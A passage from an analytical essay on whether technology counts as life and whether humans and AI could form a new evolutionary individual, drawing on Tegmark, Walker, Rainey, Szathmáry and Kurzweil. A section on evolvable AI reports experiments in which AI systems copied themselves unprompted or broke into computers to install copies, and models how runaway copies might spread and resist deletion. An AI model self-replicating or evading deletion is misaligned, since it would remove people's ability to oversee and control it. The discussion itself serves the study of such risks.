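In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark divides life into stages according to which parts of itself it can redesign. He defines life as a process that can maintain its complexity and replicate. Its "hardware" is the matter it is made of, and its "software" is the information that determines what it does.

| Stage | Hardware | Software | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
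| Life 1.0 | Evolves | Evolves | Bacteria |
| Life 2.0 | Evolves | Largely designed | People |
| Life 3.0 | Designed | Designed | None yet |

A bacterium that swims towards sugar can't learn a new behaviour. Its descendants may acquire one, but only through mutation and selection over many generations. A person can learn Italian in a few years. Tegmark estimates that the connections in a human brain hold about 100 terabytes of information and human DNA only about one gigabyte, so most of what adults know cannot have come from their genes. But a person can't double the size of their brain by learning, whereas Tegmark's Life 3.0 could give itself a brain twice the size.

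Tegmark puts humanity at Life 2.0, or perhaps at 2.1 because surgeons can implant pacemakers and artificial knees. He thought Life 3.0 might arrive within a century. One could argue for a slightly higher number now. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. This changed their hardware, although the girls did not choose the change themselves. AI systems write much of the code for their successors, but people still build and run the factories that make the chips.

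Tegmark's stages of life include less technology than Kelly's kingdom. A hammer can't redesign anything, so on Tegmark's scale it is something that Life 2.0 makes. Technology becomes a stage of life only when a machine maintains and copies itself and can rebuild itself, which people could check. The weak point is Tegmark's definition of life, which may be too broad. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm copied itself to thousands of computers without losing complexity, but few people would call it alive.

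### Do machines meet a definition of life?

Other definitions of life have the same problem. In her essay *AI Is Life*, the astrobiologist Sara Walker points out that a definition that requires self-reproduction excludes viruses, and one that requires only the consumption of energy includes fire. A NASA working group proposed defining life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Walker objects that only populations evolve, so no single animal qualifies, and that nobody has shown that life must be chemical.

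No definition is good enough to settle the matter alone, but they do show where technology falls short. The results depend heavily on whether one counts people as part of the technium:

| Test | A single machine | The technium without people | The technium with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism: uses energy and materials to build its own body | No | Not for long | Yes |
| Self-maintenance: replaces its worn-out parts | Hardly ever | Not for long | Yes |
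| Chemical system | Only in part | Only in part | Only in part |
| Darwinian evolution | Its design can evolve | No, there is only one | No, there is only one |

Kelly's evidence that technology has a metabolism is its energy use. He says that animals run on about one to ten watts per kilogram and that the servers in a data centre use nearly as much. He adds that more energy flows through a gram of sunflower than through a gram of the sun. This is true, because the sun is so heavy that it gives off only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a resting person gives off more than one. But a 50-gram candle burning at 80 watts gives off 1,600 watts per kilogram, roughly a thousand times as much as a person, so a high energy flow per kilogram doesn't show that something is alive. Unlike a plant, which uses energy to grow, a server uses electricity to process data and gains no mass.

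Kelly estimates that about three quarters of the energy people use serves technology rather than people, since most of a car's fuel goes into moving the car itself. This is an odd way to count, because moving the car serves the people in it, just as the energy a snail spends carrying its shell serves the snail.

Self-maintenance is harder for individual machines than Kelly's examples suggest. *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* (Cooperman, 2023) mentions one of them, electrical grids that repair themselves. Software can reroute power around a broken line within seconds, but a crew has to repair the line. The technium as a whole does better, because tools such as saws and hammers are used to make replacements for each other. Kelly is right that this could make the whole alive even if no part is, since a living cell is also made of parts that aren't alive.

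But people operate the tools, and Kelly told his Carnegie audience that he includes people in the technium "because we're connected to it". Any system that includes eight billion people feeds itself, grows and makes repairs, but so does a village. Without people, the power stations would run out of fuel and the technium would soon stop working.

Kelly can reply that the dependence runs both ways, since he thinks people would die within six weeks if every tool vanished. Dependence alone doesn't rule out being alive, since a tapeworm can't live without a host. But a tapeworm builds its own body from the food it takes in, whereas machines are built by people. If robots ever mined the ore, made the chips and assembled more robots, the middle column of the table would change, and running on electricity would be a weak reason to deny that such a system had a metabolism.

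### A population of one

The last row of the table is a more serious problem for the technium, and including or excluding people doesn't solve it. Natural selection needs a Darwinian population, which must have more than one member. In Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, Kelly concedes that there is only one technium, "an N=1 study". He says this makes the laws of its development hard to find. Because there is only one, the technium also has no rivals and no offspring to inherit its strengths, so selection can act on designs, companies or societies inside it but not on the whole.

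Biologists made the same objection to the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and the Earth together keep the planet fit for life. In the early 1980s W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins pointed out that the Earth had not competed with a population of other planets, so selection could not have built such a mechanism. Doolittle later softened his view and suggested that lasting longer might count as a kind of selection. That might explain why a surviving planet or technium is durable, but not how either could acquire a complicated set of organs, which in animals took many generations of copying.

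There may once have been several techniums. Kelly counts five in prehistory, when the Americas, Europe, Asia, Africa and Australia had little contact with one another. He says that some sixty early technologies, such as pottery and weaving, appeared in a similar order on each continent. But five is a very small population, and none was the offspring of another in any clear sense. People also borrowed freely between continents once they were in contact. Europeans took maize and potatoes from the Americas, and the peoples of the Great Plains took up horses and guns.

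Technology on the Pacific islands came closer to meeting the requirements for selection. Settlers took a whole set of tools and crops to a new island, where it changed, and later voyagers might take the changed set to another. These sets had parents and offspring, and sometimes rivals on the next island. However, they travelled with entire communities, so it is hard to tell whether selection acted on the tools or on the people who had them. Shipping and telegraph cables have since connected nearly all such places. Technology fits the definition of a Darwinian population less well the more it resembles the single connected system Kelly describes. A self-supporting colony on Mars might be the technium's first real offspring.

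### Life without being alive

Walker avoids the problem by arguing that life is a lineage of information, about 3.8 billion years old, rather than an individual. She considers technology part of this lineage because it could not exist without everything that came before. ChatGPT, for example, could not exist without human language, which could not exist without apes. She defines "life" as anything that only evolution and selection can produce, and "alive" as actively carrying on that evolution. She therefore classes dead cats, pencils and satellites as life, but not as alive.

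Under this definition, Walker's statement that technology "is life" is true, but it is a much weaker claim than Butler's, since nobody thinks that satellites form by chance. A spider's web would also count as life. Her argument establishes that technology descends from living things, but leaves open whether any of it is alive now.

We also can't infer much about how technology will affect the rest of life from the fact that it descends from life. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), which draws on Walker's book *Life as No One Knows It*, concludes that the role of technology is "not to replace, but to expand the biosphere". But cyanobacteria were also part of life's lineage, and the oxygen they added to the air more than two billion years ago was poisonous to many other microbes.

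Walker and the chemist Leroy Cronin have tried to make lineage measurable. *The Physics of Causation* (Cronin and Walker, 2026) uses a number called the assembly index, which is the smallest number of joining steps needed to make an object if anything already made can be reused as a part. The word BANANA has an index of 4 because it can be made by joining N to A, NA to another NA, B to A, and then BA to NANA. Adding one letter at a time would take five steps.

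Each step opens up more possibilities, so without selection a fixed supply of material spreads more and more thinly over them. Suppose that a sample contains N objects, that each step offers b new possibilities, and that all routes are equally likely. The expected number of copies of any particular object after d steps is then

N / (1 + b)^(d + 1)

An instrument that needs at least M copies to detect something will find nothing with an index above

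a = ⌊ln(N/M) / ln(1 + b)⌋ − 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For example, let N be 10^23, M a million and b 9. Each step divides the expected number of copies by ten, and the limit is 16. If N were 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, the limit would still be only 73. Cronin and Walker infer that any object found in many copies above the limit is alive or a product of life. Their example is Taxol, a cancer drug whose molecules are far too intricate to form by chance. The bark of the Pacific yew contains about 10^16 of them per gram.

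The assumption that all routes are equally likely is doubtful, because chemistry favours some reactions over others even without life, as when crystals grow. In 2024 the mineralogist Robert Hazen and his colleagues calculated that some clusters of atoms in minerals have indices as high as those of large biological molecules. Cronin and Walker also use "selection" to mean "reducing a set of options to only those that persist over time". In that sense the sea selects pebbles by grinding away the soft ones, although pebbles inherit nothing. An object above the limit therefore need not belong to a Darwinian population.

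The idea is more promising as a way of detecting life, and it works as well for machines as for molecules. A thousand identical phones on Mars would be strong evidence of life somewhere, even if none of them worked.

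## Could technology bring about a major evolutionary transition?

In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published the list of major evolutionary transitions that Kelly adapted. Its last entry was the step from primate groups to human societies with language, so they already accepted that a major transition could take place in culture. Other writers have since proposed digital data, human groups, and partnerships between people and AI as the next transition. Whether any of these qualifies depends on which of two criteria we use.

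### The list and the criteria

Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, saw no theoretical reason for evolving lineages to become more complex, and no evidence that they generally do. But cells with nuclei are more complex than bacteria, and animals are more complex than single cells. They suggested that such increases came from a few transitions, each of which changed how living things store and pass on information (the information criterion). The reproduction criterion comes from their observation that "entities that were capable of independent replication before the transition" could often replicate afterwards only as parts of a larger unit (quoted in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*).

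*Early evolution without a tree of life* gives the original eight transitions. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, cut them to seven:

| 1995 list | 2015 list | What stopped reproducing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules in compartments | Protocells | Free-floating genes |
| Chromosomes | Part of the origin of protocells | Separate genes |
| DNA and proteins, from RNA | The genetic code and the first bacteria-like cells | Sets of molecules with partly different codes |
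| Cells with nuclei (eukaryotes) | Unchanged | The bacteria that became mitochondria |
| Sex | Part of the origin of eukaryotes | Single organisms, which now needed a mate |
| Not listed | Plastids, which capture light in plant cells | Light-capturing bacteria |
| Many-celled life | Unchanged | Single cells |
| Colonies | Animal societies with non-breeding workers | Solitary animals |
| Human societies with language | Unchanged | Disputed |

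Szathmáry dropped sex as a separate entry because a mating pair does not produce more mating pairs as units or become part of anything larger.

A change can meet one criterion but not the other. Language gave people a new way to pass on information, but people who speak can still have children without merging into a larger organism. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, therefore leave out language, sex and the genetic code, and count only transitions that produce a new evolutionary individual. They require that the parts can no longer reproduce alone and that hardly any conflict remains between them. AI may count as the next major transition under the information criterion but not under this one.

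### Relatives and strangers

The biologist David Queller divided the transitions that produce new individuals into two kinds. In a fraternal transition, similar units stay together, usually because they are relatives. In an egalitarian transition, different kinds of units join and contribute their own abilities.

Many-celled life is the standard fraternal case. An animal begins as one fertilised egg, whose descendants stick together after they divide. The first benefit was probably size, which makes a clump of cells harder to eat, and only later did the cells specialise. A skin cell leaves no descendants outside the body it belongs to. Hamilton's rule explains how selection can favour this. Helping pays, in evolutionary terms, if

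rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B the benefit to the one it helps, and r how closely they are related. Cells from the same egg have an r of 1, so helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Between full siblings r is a half, and the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Some slime moulds form bodies in another way, by gathering cells from their surroundings, which may be unrelated. Some of the cells cheat by avoiding the parts of the body that die. West and colleagues report that bodies whose cells can't go back to living alone have evolved only where daughter cells stay together.

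The eukaryotic cell is the standard example of an egalitarian transition. Around two billion years ago, a single-celled organism called an archaeon took in a bacterium, whose descendants became mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy. (Biologists still disagree about whether the host could already swallow other cells.) The partners were not close relatives, so kinship could not align their interests. Neither could leave reproduction to the other, because an archaeon can't give birth to a bacterium. Their interests aligned once the bacterium passed only from a host cell to its daughters, because it could then leave descendants only if the host did. Over time, the bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes or passed them to the nucleus, and human mitochondria now have only 37.

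People and machines are not relatives, so any evolutionary transition that joined them would have to be egalitarian. It would depend on their reproduction becoming tied together, and usefulness alone would not be enough.

### Data as a third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore counts genes as the first replicator and memes, Dawkins's term for units of culture, as the second. Since 2008 she has argued that machines are giving rise to a third, which she first called "temes", short for technological memes. For this third replicator, machines must do the copying, varying and selecting. Printed books don't qualify, because people write them and decide which to reprint.

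*Cognition spaces* (2026) describes memes as passive replicators, which for most of history could survive only in minds and social institutions. Language models can now recombine them outside any mind. An online advertising system comes close to Blackmore's standard, since software can write a hundred versions of an advertisement, copy them to millions of screens and drop those that attract few clicks. But the clicks come from people, so human taste still determines much of the selection. If most visitors were AI agents choosing products for other software, machines would do the varying, copying and selecting.

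Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp compared digital and biological information in *Information in the Biosphere* (2016). They estimated that people had stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes of digital data by 2014. Four letters of DNA fit into one byte, so the genomes of all 7.2 billion people then alive would have taken up about 10¹⁹ bytes, roughly 500 times less. All the DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. If storage grew by 38 percent a year, it would reach that amount after

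ln(1.3 × 10³⁷ / 5 × 10²¹) / ln(1.38) ≈ 110 years

At 30 percent a year, it would take about 135.

These totals are weak evidence for or against a transition, because both consist mostly of copies. Any two people share about 99.9 percent of their DNA, and a film on a million phones is counted a million times. The transitions on the list don't depend on volume either. For example, speech is on the list, although people stored nothing outside their heads when they began to speak.

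A better test asks what the information can do. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, look for a code of symbols, an interpreter that turns the code into action, and a loop in which the code helps to specify its own interpreter. If C is the code and I the interpreter, they need a stable pair for which

I = f(C) and C = g(I)

DNA passes because it encodes the molecules that read it, and those molecules help build the cell that copies it. They think language passes too, but treat writing as an extension of language rather than a new threshold.

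Software can do part of what self-reproduction requires. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions for a chip, can translate its own source text, and computers store the designs of the chips that run them. However, turning those designs into chips takes factories full of people. Technology could fully reproduce itself if a factory could use stored instructions to build its own replacement, including the computers that read those instructions.

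Digital data currently meet the information criterion about as well as writing does, and writing was never listed as a major transition. They fail the reproduction criterion because no living thing that used to reproduce alone now needs a computer file to reproduce. Showing that Blackmore's replicator exists would require following a population of files through many rounds of copying and finding that machines, not human choices, determined which variants spread.

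### Human groups bound by culture

In 2025 Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argued in the journal *BioScience* that a transition is already under way in humans. They think culture is overtaking genes as the main source of human adaptation. Culture solves problems long before genes could. For example, short-sighted people wear glasses, and surgeons deliver babies who could not have been born otherwise. They also think groups increasingly matter more than individuals, because hospitals and schools belong to whole societies. If this continued long enough, a society might become something like an organism.

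Culture varies between groups much more than genes do. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that about 8 percent of the cultural variation among people in neighbouring countries lies between the countries, compared with about half a percent of the genetic variation. Selection between groups therefore has more variation to act on in culture than in genes. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that such a transition had already happened more than half a million years ago, when closed bands of people, each with its own culture, became a new kind of unit.

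In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Paul Rainey finds such proposals unconvincing. Rainey is an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, Germany, who studies how single cells become groups. A beehive produces daughter hives that resemble it, but a society rarely produces daughter societies. He compares one society expanding at another's expense to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in Britain, which did not turn squirrel populations into organisms. To make groups reproduce reliably, a government would have to ban migration and marriage between them and split the successful ones in two. He thinks people would abandon these rules as soon as nobody enforced them.

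Ancient Greek colonies are perhaps the best counterexample. Corinth founded Syracuse in about 733 BC, and the settlers took their dialect, gods and customs with them, so Syracuse was fairly clearly a daughter society. But its people could marry outsiders or move elsewhere, and a Corinthian family did not need Corinth to have children.

Modern medicine makes people more dependent. Some couples can have children only with the help of a fertility clinic. But they could use a clinic in Denmark or Japan, so they depend on medicine in general rather than on membership of a particular group. West and colleagues conclude that humans meet neither of their conditions, since people can reproduce outside their groups and considerable conflict remains within them. Waring and Wood's candidate clearly meets the information criterion, as language did, but it fails the reproduction criterion. The evidence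 for a transition would be convincing if societies regularly split into similar daughter societies and people could no longer raise children after leaving the society they were born into.

### People and AI as one individual

Rainey is perhaps more hopeful about partnerships with AI. In September 2025 he and the biologist Michael Hochberg published an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asking whether people and AI could become one evolutionary individual. They suggest that AI might become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", as quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). People would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would process the information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*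 (2025).

The proposed early signs of such a transition are that AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what they learn, that people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and that people are coming to rely on AI. These signs are real, but they don't distinguish AI from the telephone, which also changed whom people married. It is harder to explain how a person and a machine could reproduce as a pair when the machine can't reproduce.

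Rainey answers that their surroundings could do it for them, which he calls ecological scaffolding. His 2023 paper describes an experiment that Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell ran to show how this works. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 yellowest wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used the samples to start 60 new wells. A sample from an evenly mixed well usually has between 45 and 55 green cells, so the new wells resemble their parents, but only roughly.

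The green strain grew slightly faster, and when Rogers and McConnell picked wells at random, it had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the yellowest wells, both strains survived. Neither strain could reproduce as part of a pair on its own, but pairs reproduced because of how the experimenters moved the samples.

The experiment shows that outsiders can make a combination of two lineages into a Darwinian population, but not that the combination would hold together without them. Rainey expects strains under such selection to evolve ways to keep the balance themselves, and he has a mathematical model in which they do, but Rogers and McConnell's bacteria had not yet done so.

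The human version would need only a law requiring every child to receive an AI device with the algorithms that their parents' devices had developed through years of use. Children would then inherit both genes and software, and families with a good combination might leave more descendants. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps still on them. People have also passed on tools such as hammers, but AI devices differ because they can learn from their owners and adjust what they do.

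### Rainey's three routes

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses the idea that technology could bring about a major evolutionary transition. A transition is autogenic when one partner comes from inside the other's lineage. A transition involving people and AI would be autogenic because people made AI, whereas mitochondria came from outside their host.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Would human–AI pairs form a new Darwinian population? | What would show it |
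|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | No, its developers update it | No, although it may change which people do well | Nothing, unless the pair itself began to reproduce |
| AI lineages | Yes, and they form partnerships with people | Yes, if both partners come to reproduce together | AI lineages that die out when their human partners leave no descendants |
| Inherited AI | Yes, when a family passes it on | Yes | Children whose AI resembles their parents', and families whose number of descendants depends on the combination |

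Rainey thinks current language models mostly fit the description of persistent AI. A company retrains its model, keeps the improvements and replaces the old version, much as a city rebuilds its streets. The model accumulates changes without leaving separate, competing offspring. It could still affect human evolution by changing which people have children.

This describes a closed chatbot better than a model with weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that anyone can download. Developers adapt such models in thousands of ways, then copy and build on the successful versions. Those designs meet Lewontin's conditions about as well as cornets do. But developers choose what to copy, and the models' reproduction isn't tied to any person's, so they form a Darwinian population of designs rather than of human–AI pairs.

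Some theorists doubt that evolution requires reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve because some members persist and change while others disappear. On that view, persistent AI systems might evolve by outlasting their rivals. This would widen the definition of evolution but not meet the reproduction criterion.

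Rainey uses transmissible cancers to show that a part can leave the lineage that produced it. Ordinary tumours die with their host, but a few in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish can spread to other animals. The devils pass theirs on when they bite each other's faces. The dog tumour has outlived the dog it came from by thousands of years, and its cells compete, mutate and evolve as a population of their own. Rainey argues that if cells from a body can do this, something people made might also become a separate lineage. It might remain harmful, as the cancers have, or become part of a larger whole.

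The comparison shows that such an origin is possible, but it makes the step look easier than it would be for AI. A tumour cell inherits everything it needs to divide and only has to escape the controls that normally stop it. An AI model can copy its files but can't make a chip or a power station, so it would have to acquire most of the equivalent of what a tumour cell inherits.

Inherited AI avoids this problem, because people would do the copying, but it would be very slow. Suppose that 1 percent of families have a combination of genes and software that gives them 5 percent more descendants per generation than everyone else. The odds of finding it grow by a factor of 1.05 each generation, and reaching half the population takes

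ln(99) / ln(1.05) ≈ 94 generations

At 27 years per generation, that is about 2,500 years. AI companies replace their models every few years at most, so whatever a child inherited would probably be obsolete before the child grew up. Selection could act on the pair only if families kept some part of the software stable for centuries.

Companies may be a better candidate, as Rainey suggests near the end of his 2026 paper. They vary and compete, but they don't usually have offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system, hire new people and start a similar company within weeks. Franchises already do something like this with an operating manual, although the parent company usually keeps control. If AI-run companies founded independent copies of themselves, and the more successful ones founded more, they would form a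 Darwinian population. They would still not meet the reproduction criterion as long as their employees could leave and have children elsewhere.

If a human–AI individual formed, people might not control it. The archaeon's side of the partnership became the cell's control centre, while the bacterium became its energy supply. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the bacterium's position even though they created their partner. Hochberg is less worried and calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". Neither claims that it is happening now, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper is not a prediction. Reproducing as one unit would not make the pair one mind, since an oak tree does so without having a mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats whether human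 and AI would share a mind as a separate question.

### Could AI evolve without us?

AI lineages would have to exist before they could form the partnership Rainey describes. Szathmáry thinks they might, and that they would be dangerous. In April 2026 he published a warning with the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems reproduce in an open environment and nobody directs selection. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute in Hungary, such systems could evolve much faster than animals because they could pass on what they had learned and redesign themselves.

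In the institute's announcement, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement alone would not meet his reproduction criterion, because humans would not become parts of anything. It would also differ from earlier transitions. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* notes that the simpler forms usually survived alongside the new ones, as bacteria have. An AI lineage could more plausibly meet the information criterion by becoming a new system of inheritance that no longer depended on people.

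The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks it is further away, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares current AI to a domesticated animal. Developers use variation and selection to improve models and prompts, but they set the goals and decide what gets copied. *The Selfish Machine* reserves the word "feral" for systems that reproduce without human supervision.

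*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeders can lose control too, because they can test only how a complicated system behaves, and tests may miss rare failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which models broke into computers and installed copies there. It concedes that these abilities did not come from evolution. Much of the rest of the reply is about precaution, which may be a good reason to regulate early but is not evidence of how close the danger is.

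The experiments bring the ecosystem scenario nearer, but it requires more than copying. Suppose each copy of a runaway program makes R further copies, on average, before someone deletes it. If R is 0.8, a hundred copies will dwindle to about one after 20 rounds, and if R is 1.2, they will grow to about 3,800. But computers copy files almost perfectly, so all 3,800 would be the same, and selection could not favor some over others. The program would also have to change as it spread, for example by retraining its copies or rewriting their instructions, and some of the changes would have to help it spread further.

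Outsiders could measure how capable an AI system is of evolving. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess this, with thresholds that would trigger controls. The clearest sign that an AI lineage was wild would be that it persisted despite attempts to delete it, and that its later versions survived those attempts better than the earlier ones.

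### Symbiosis as the engine of complexity

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, gives partnership a much larger role. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that life becomes more complex mainly when things that already reproduce join together, and that mutation alone would be a poor source of complexity. He sees the joining of people and their machines as a continuation of the same process.

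His best evidence is *Computational Life*, a 2024 experiment he ran with colleagues. It began with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, so an average program had two or three instructions and did almost nothing. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated them again. While running, either program could overwrite the other. Nobody gave the programs a goal or rewarded them for copying themselves. In about 40 percent of the runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds. They also appeared when the experimenters turned off random mutation, which suggests that new programs could arise from combinations of old pieces.

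Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, trace the idea to Nils Aall Barricelli, who ran similar experiments in 1953 on one of the first computers, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He used a row of 512 cells, each either empty or containing a number. A 3 copied itself three cells to the right, and a −3 copied itself three cells to the left. If a copy landed where another number had been, that number determined where a further copy went. Groups of numbers that helped one another reproduce soon spread along the row. Some could repair damage, and parasites appeared that could reproduce only with a host.

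Barricelli saw that such groups matter because they can vary in many more ways than a single element can. A group of n elements, each with two possible states, can vary in 2ⁿ ways, which is 1,024 for a group of ten. However, when the same rules applied everywhere in the row, evolution eventually stopped producing anything new.

Both experiments show that joining can produce copiers and useful variety, but not that it is the main source of complexity in nature. Many-celled bodies evolved mostly because daughter cells stayed together, without unrelated cells merging. The 2024 programs also had a lot of help, because the computer always ran them and one of its basic operations was copying a byte. Ashford and colleagues note that its interpreter was fixed, so the programs never had to build the machinery that read them, whereas living cells do.

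People and machines do depend on each other, as Agüera y Arcas says. But neither has given up the ability to reproduce independently, since machines never had it and people still do. Farming comes closer to meeting the reproduction criterion. The wild ancestor of maize scatters its own seeds, but the kernels of modern maize stay on the cob until someone removes and plants them. Modern maize can therefore hardly reproduce without people, although people can reproduce without maize.

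West and colleagues count leaf-cutter ants and the fungus they grow for food as a major transition because neither can do without the other. A young queen carries a piece of the fungus in her mouth when she leaves to found a colony, so the two reproduce together. The equivalent for people and machines would be if settlers could raise children only with the machines they took along, and only the settlers' descendants could rebuild those machines.

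## Does the history of life point towards technology, and should people welcome it?

Agüera y Arcas sees the joining of people and machines as part of a process that has been building more complex life for billions of years. Kurzweil claims more boldly that evolution has been speeding up towards technology since long before people existed. Some writers who expect this trend to continue also welcome it, and think machines ought to be our successors. But predicting that future and approving of it need separate arguments, and people hold every combination of views on the two.

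### Kurzweil's epochs and milestones

In *The Six Epochs*, each epoch keeps information in a new kind of place and uses it to bring about the next epoch:

| Epoch | Where the information is | What leads to the next epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Some carbon compounds begin to copy themselves |
| Biology | DNA | Evolution produces animals with nervous systems |
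| Brains | Patterns of connected nerve cells | People imagine changes to the world and use their hands to make them |
| Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Machines acquire the abilities of brains |
| Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together | Intelligence spreads beyond the Earth |
| The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout space | – |

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, had already argued that such stages should come faster and faster, because evolution uses the best methods from one stage to create the next. By his figures, the brains of the most advanced mammals grew by about a cubic inch every 100,000 years, while computers were doubling in power roughly every year. He therefore regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

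This kind of feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration. In the growth equation X′ = gX^φ, the percentage growth rate rises only if φ is above 1, so Kurzweil needs data as well as a mechanism to show that growth accelerates.

Some of his data are good. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines, and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. But these data cover only one technology over one century. For the history of life he relies on his "Countdown to Singularity" graph, where the gaps between major events shrink from two billion years (from the first life to complex cells) to 14 years (from the personal computer to the World Wide Web). To show that his choice of events did not matter, he also plotted fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan,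 and the gaps shrink in much the same way.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected most of these lists and merged them into 28 milestones, has a lower opinion of them. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admits that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One came without dates, so he added the dates himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

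### Two lists and one formula

Although Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, his graph has the shape of a hyperbola, and Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, worked out when it would reach infinity. He divided 1 by the number of years from each milestone to the next, which gives a rate y in milestones per year. For a list of 27 of Modis's milestones, the best fit was

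y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. This has the form y = k/x, with x the number of years left until 2029, when the rate becomes infinite. It is a singularity in the growth sense. The formula gives about one milestone per century in 1829, one per thousand years in AD 29, and one per billion years two billion years ago. It matches some gaps much better than others:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone on the list | Years to the next by the formula |
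|---|---|---|---|
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| Invention of agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Renaissance and printing press | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, electricity, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had drawn up his own list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work or using any of the same sources. The two lists give the same name and date to only one event, the origin of life. Yet Panov's list fits almost the same formula as Modis's, with a singularity in 2027. Korotayev had doubted both lists until he saw how similar the formulas were. He was also struck that the population equation of 1960 has the same form and gives nearly the same date for the singularity.

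He thinks the late 2020s will mark a turn towards slower change, rather than a moment of infinitely fast change. World population stopped following a hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, and he thinks the pace of evolution as a whole has started to do the same. Panov's own calculation, which used a different method, had put the singularity in 2004.

The fits are less impressive than they look. Korotayev reports that the formula accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates, but those rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred million, so even an error of 40 percent, like the one for the mammals, barely lowers that figure. The agreement on dates is not very surprising either. Both lists end shortly before 2000 with events only decades apart, so any hyperbola fitted to them has to reach infinity soon afterwards. Panov got his last rate by counting the collapse of the Communist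 bloc in 1991 as a milestone, though few biologists would put it in the same series as the extinction of the dinosaurs.

### How a list can speed up by itself

Choosing the events can produce the whole pattern. Suppose that equally important events have happened exactly once every ten years for the past 5,120 years, so that history has not accelerated at all. A writer with room for ten events picks the latest one, then one twice as long ago, then one twice as long ago as that:

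| Years ago | 5,120 | 2,560 | 1,280 | 640 | 320 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to the next event listed | 2,560 | 1,280 | 640 | 320 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | – |

On this list, events seem to come 256 times faster at the end than at the beginning. Each gap is half of x, the number of years from the event to the present, so the rate is y = 2/x. This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, with the singularity at whatever date the list is written.

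The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the general proof. If each event happened r times as long ago as the next one, the gap after an event x years ago is x(1 − 1/r) years, which is always the same fraction of x. The post suggests that list makers space events this way because they want to cover a very long time and still include things their readers remember. A logarithmic timeline is the obvious way to do both.

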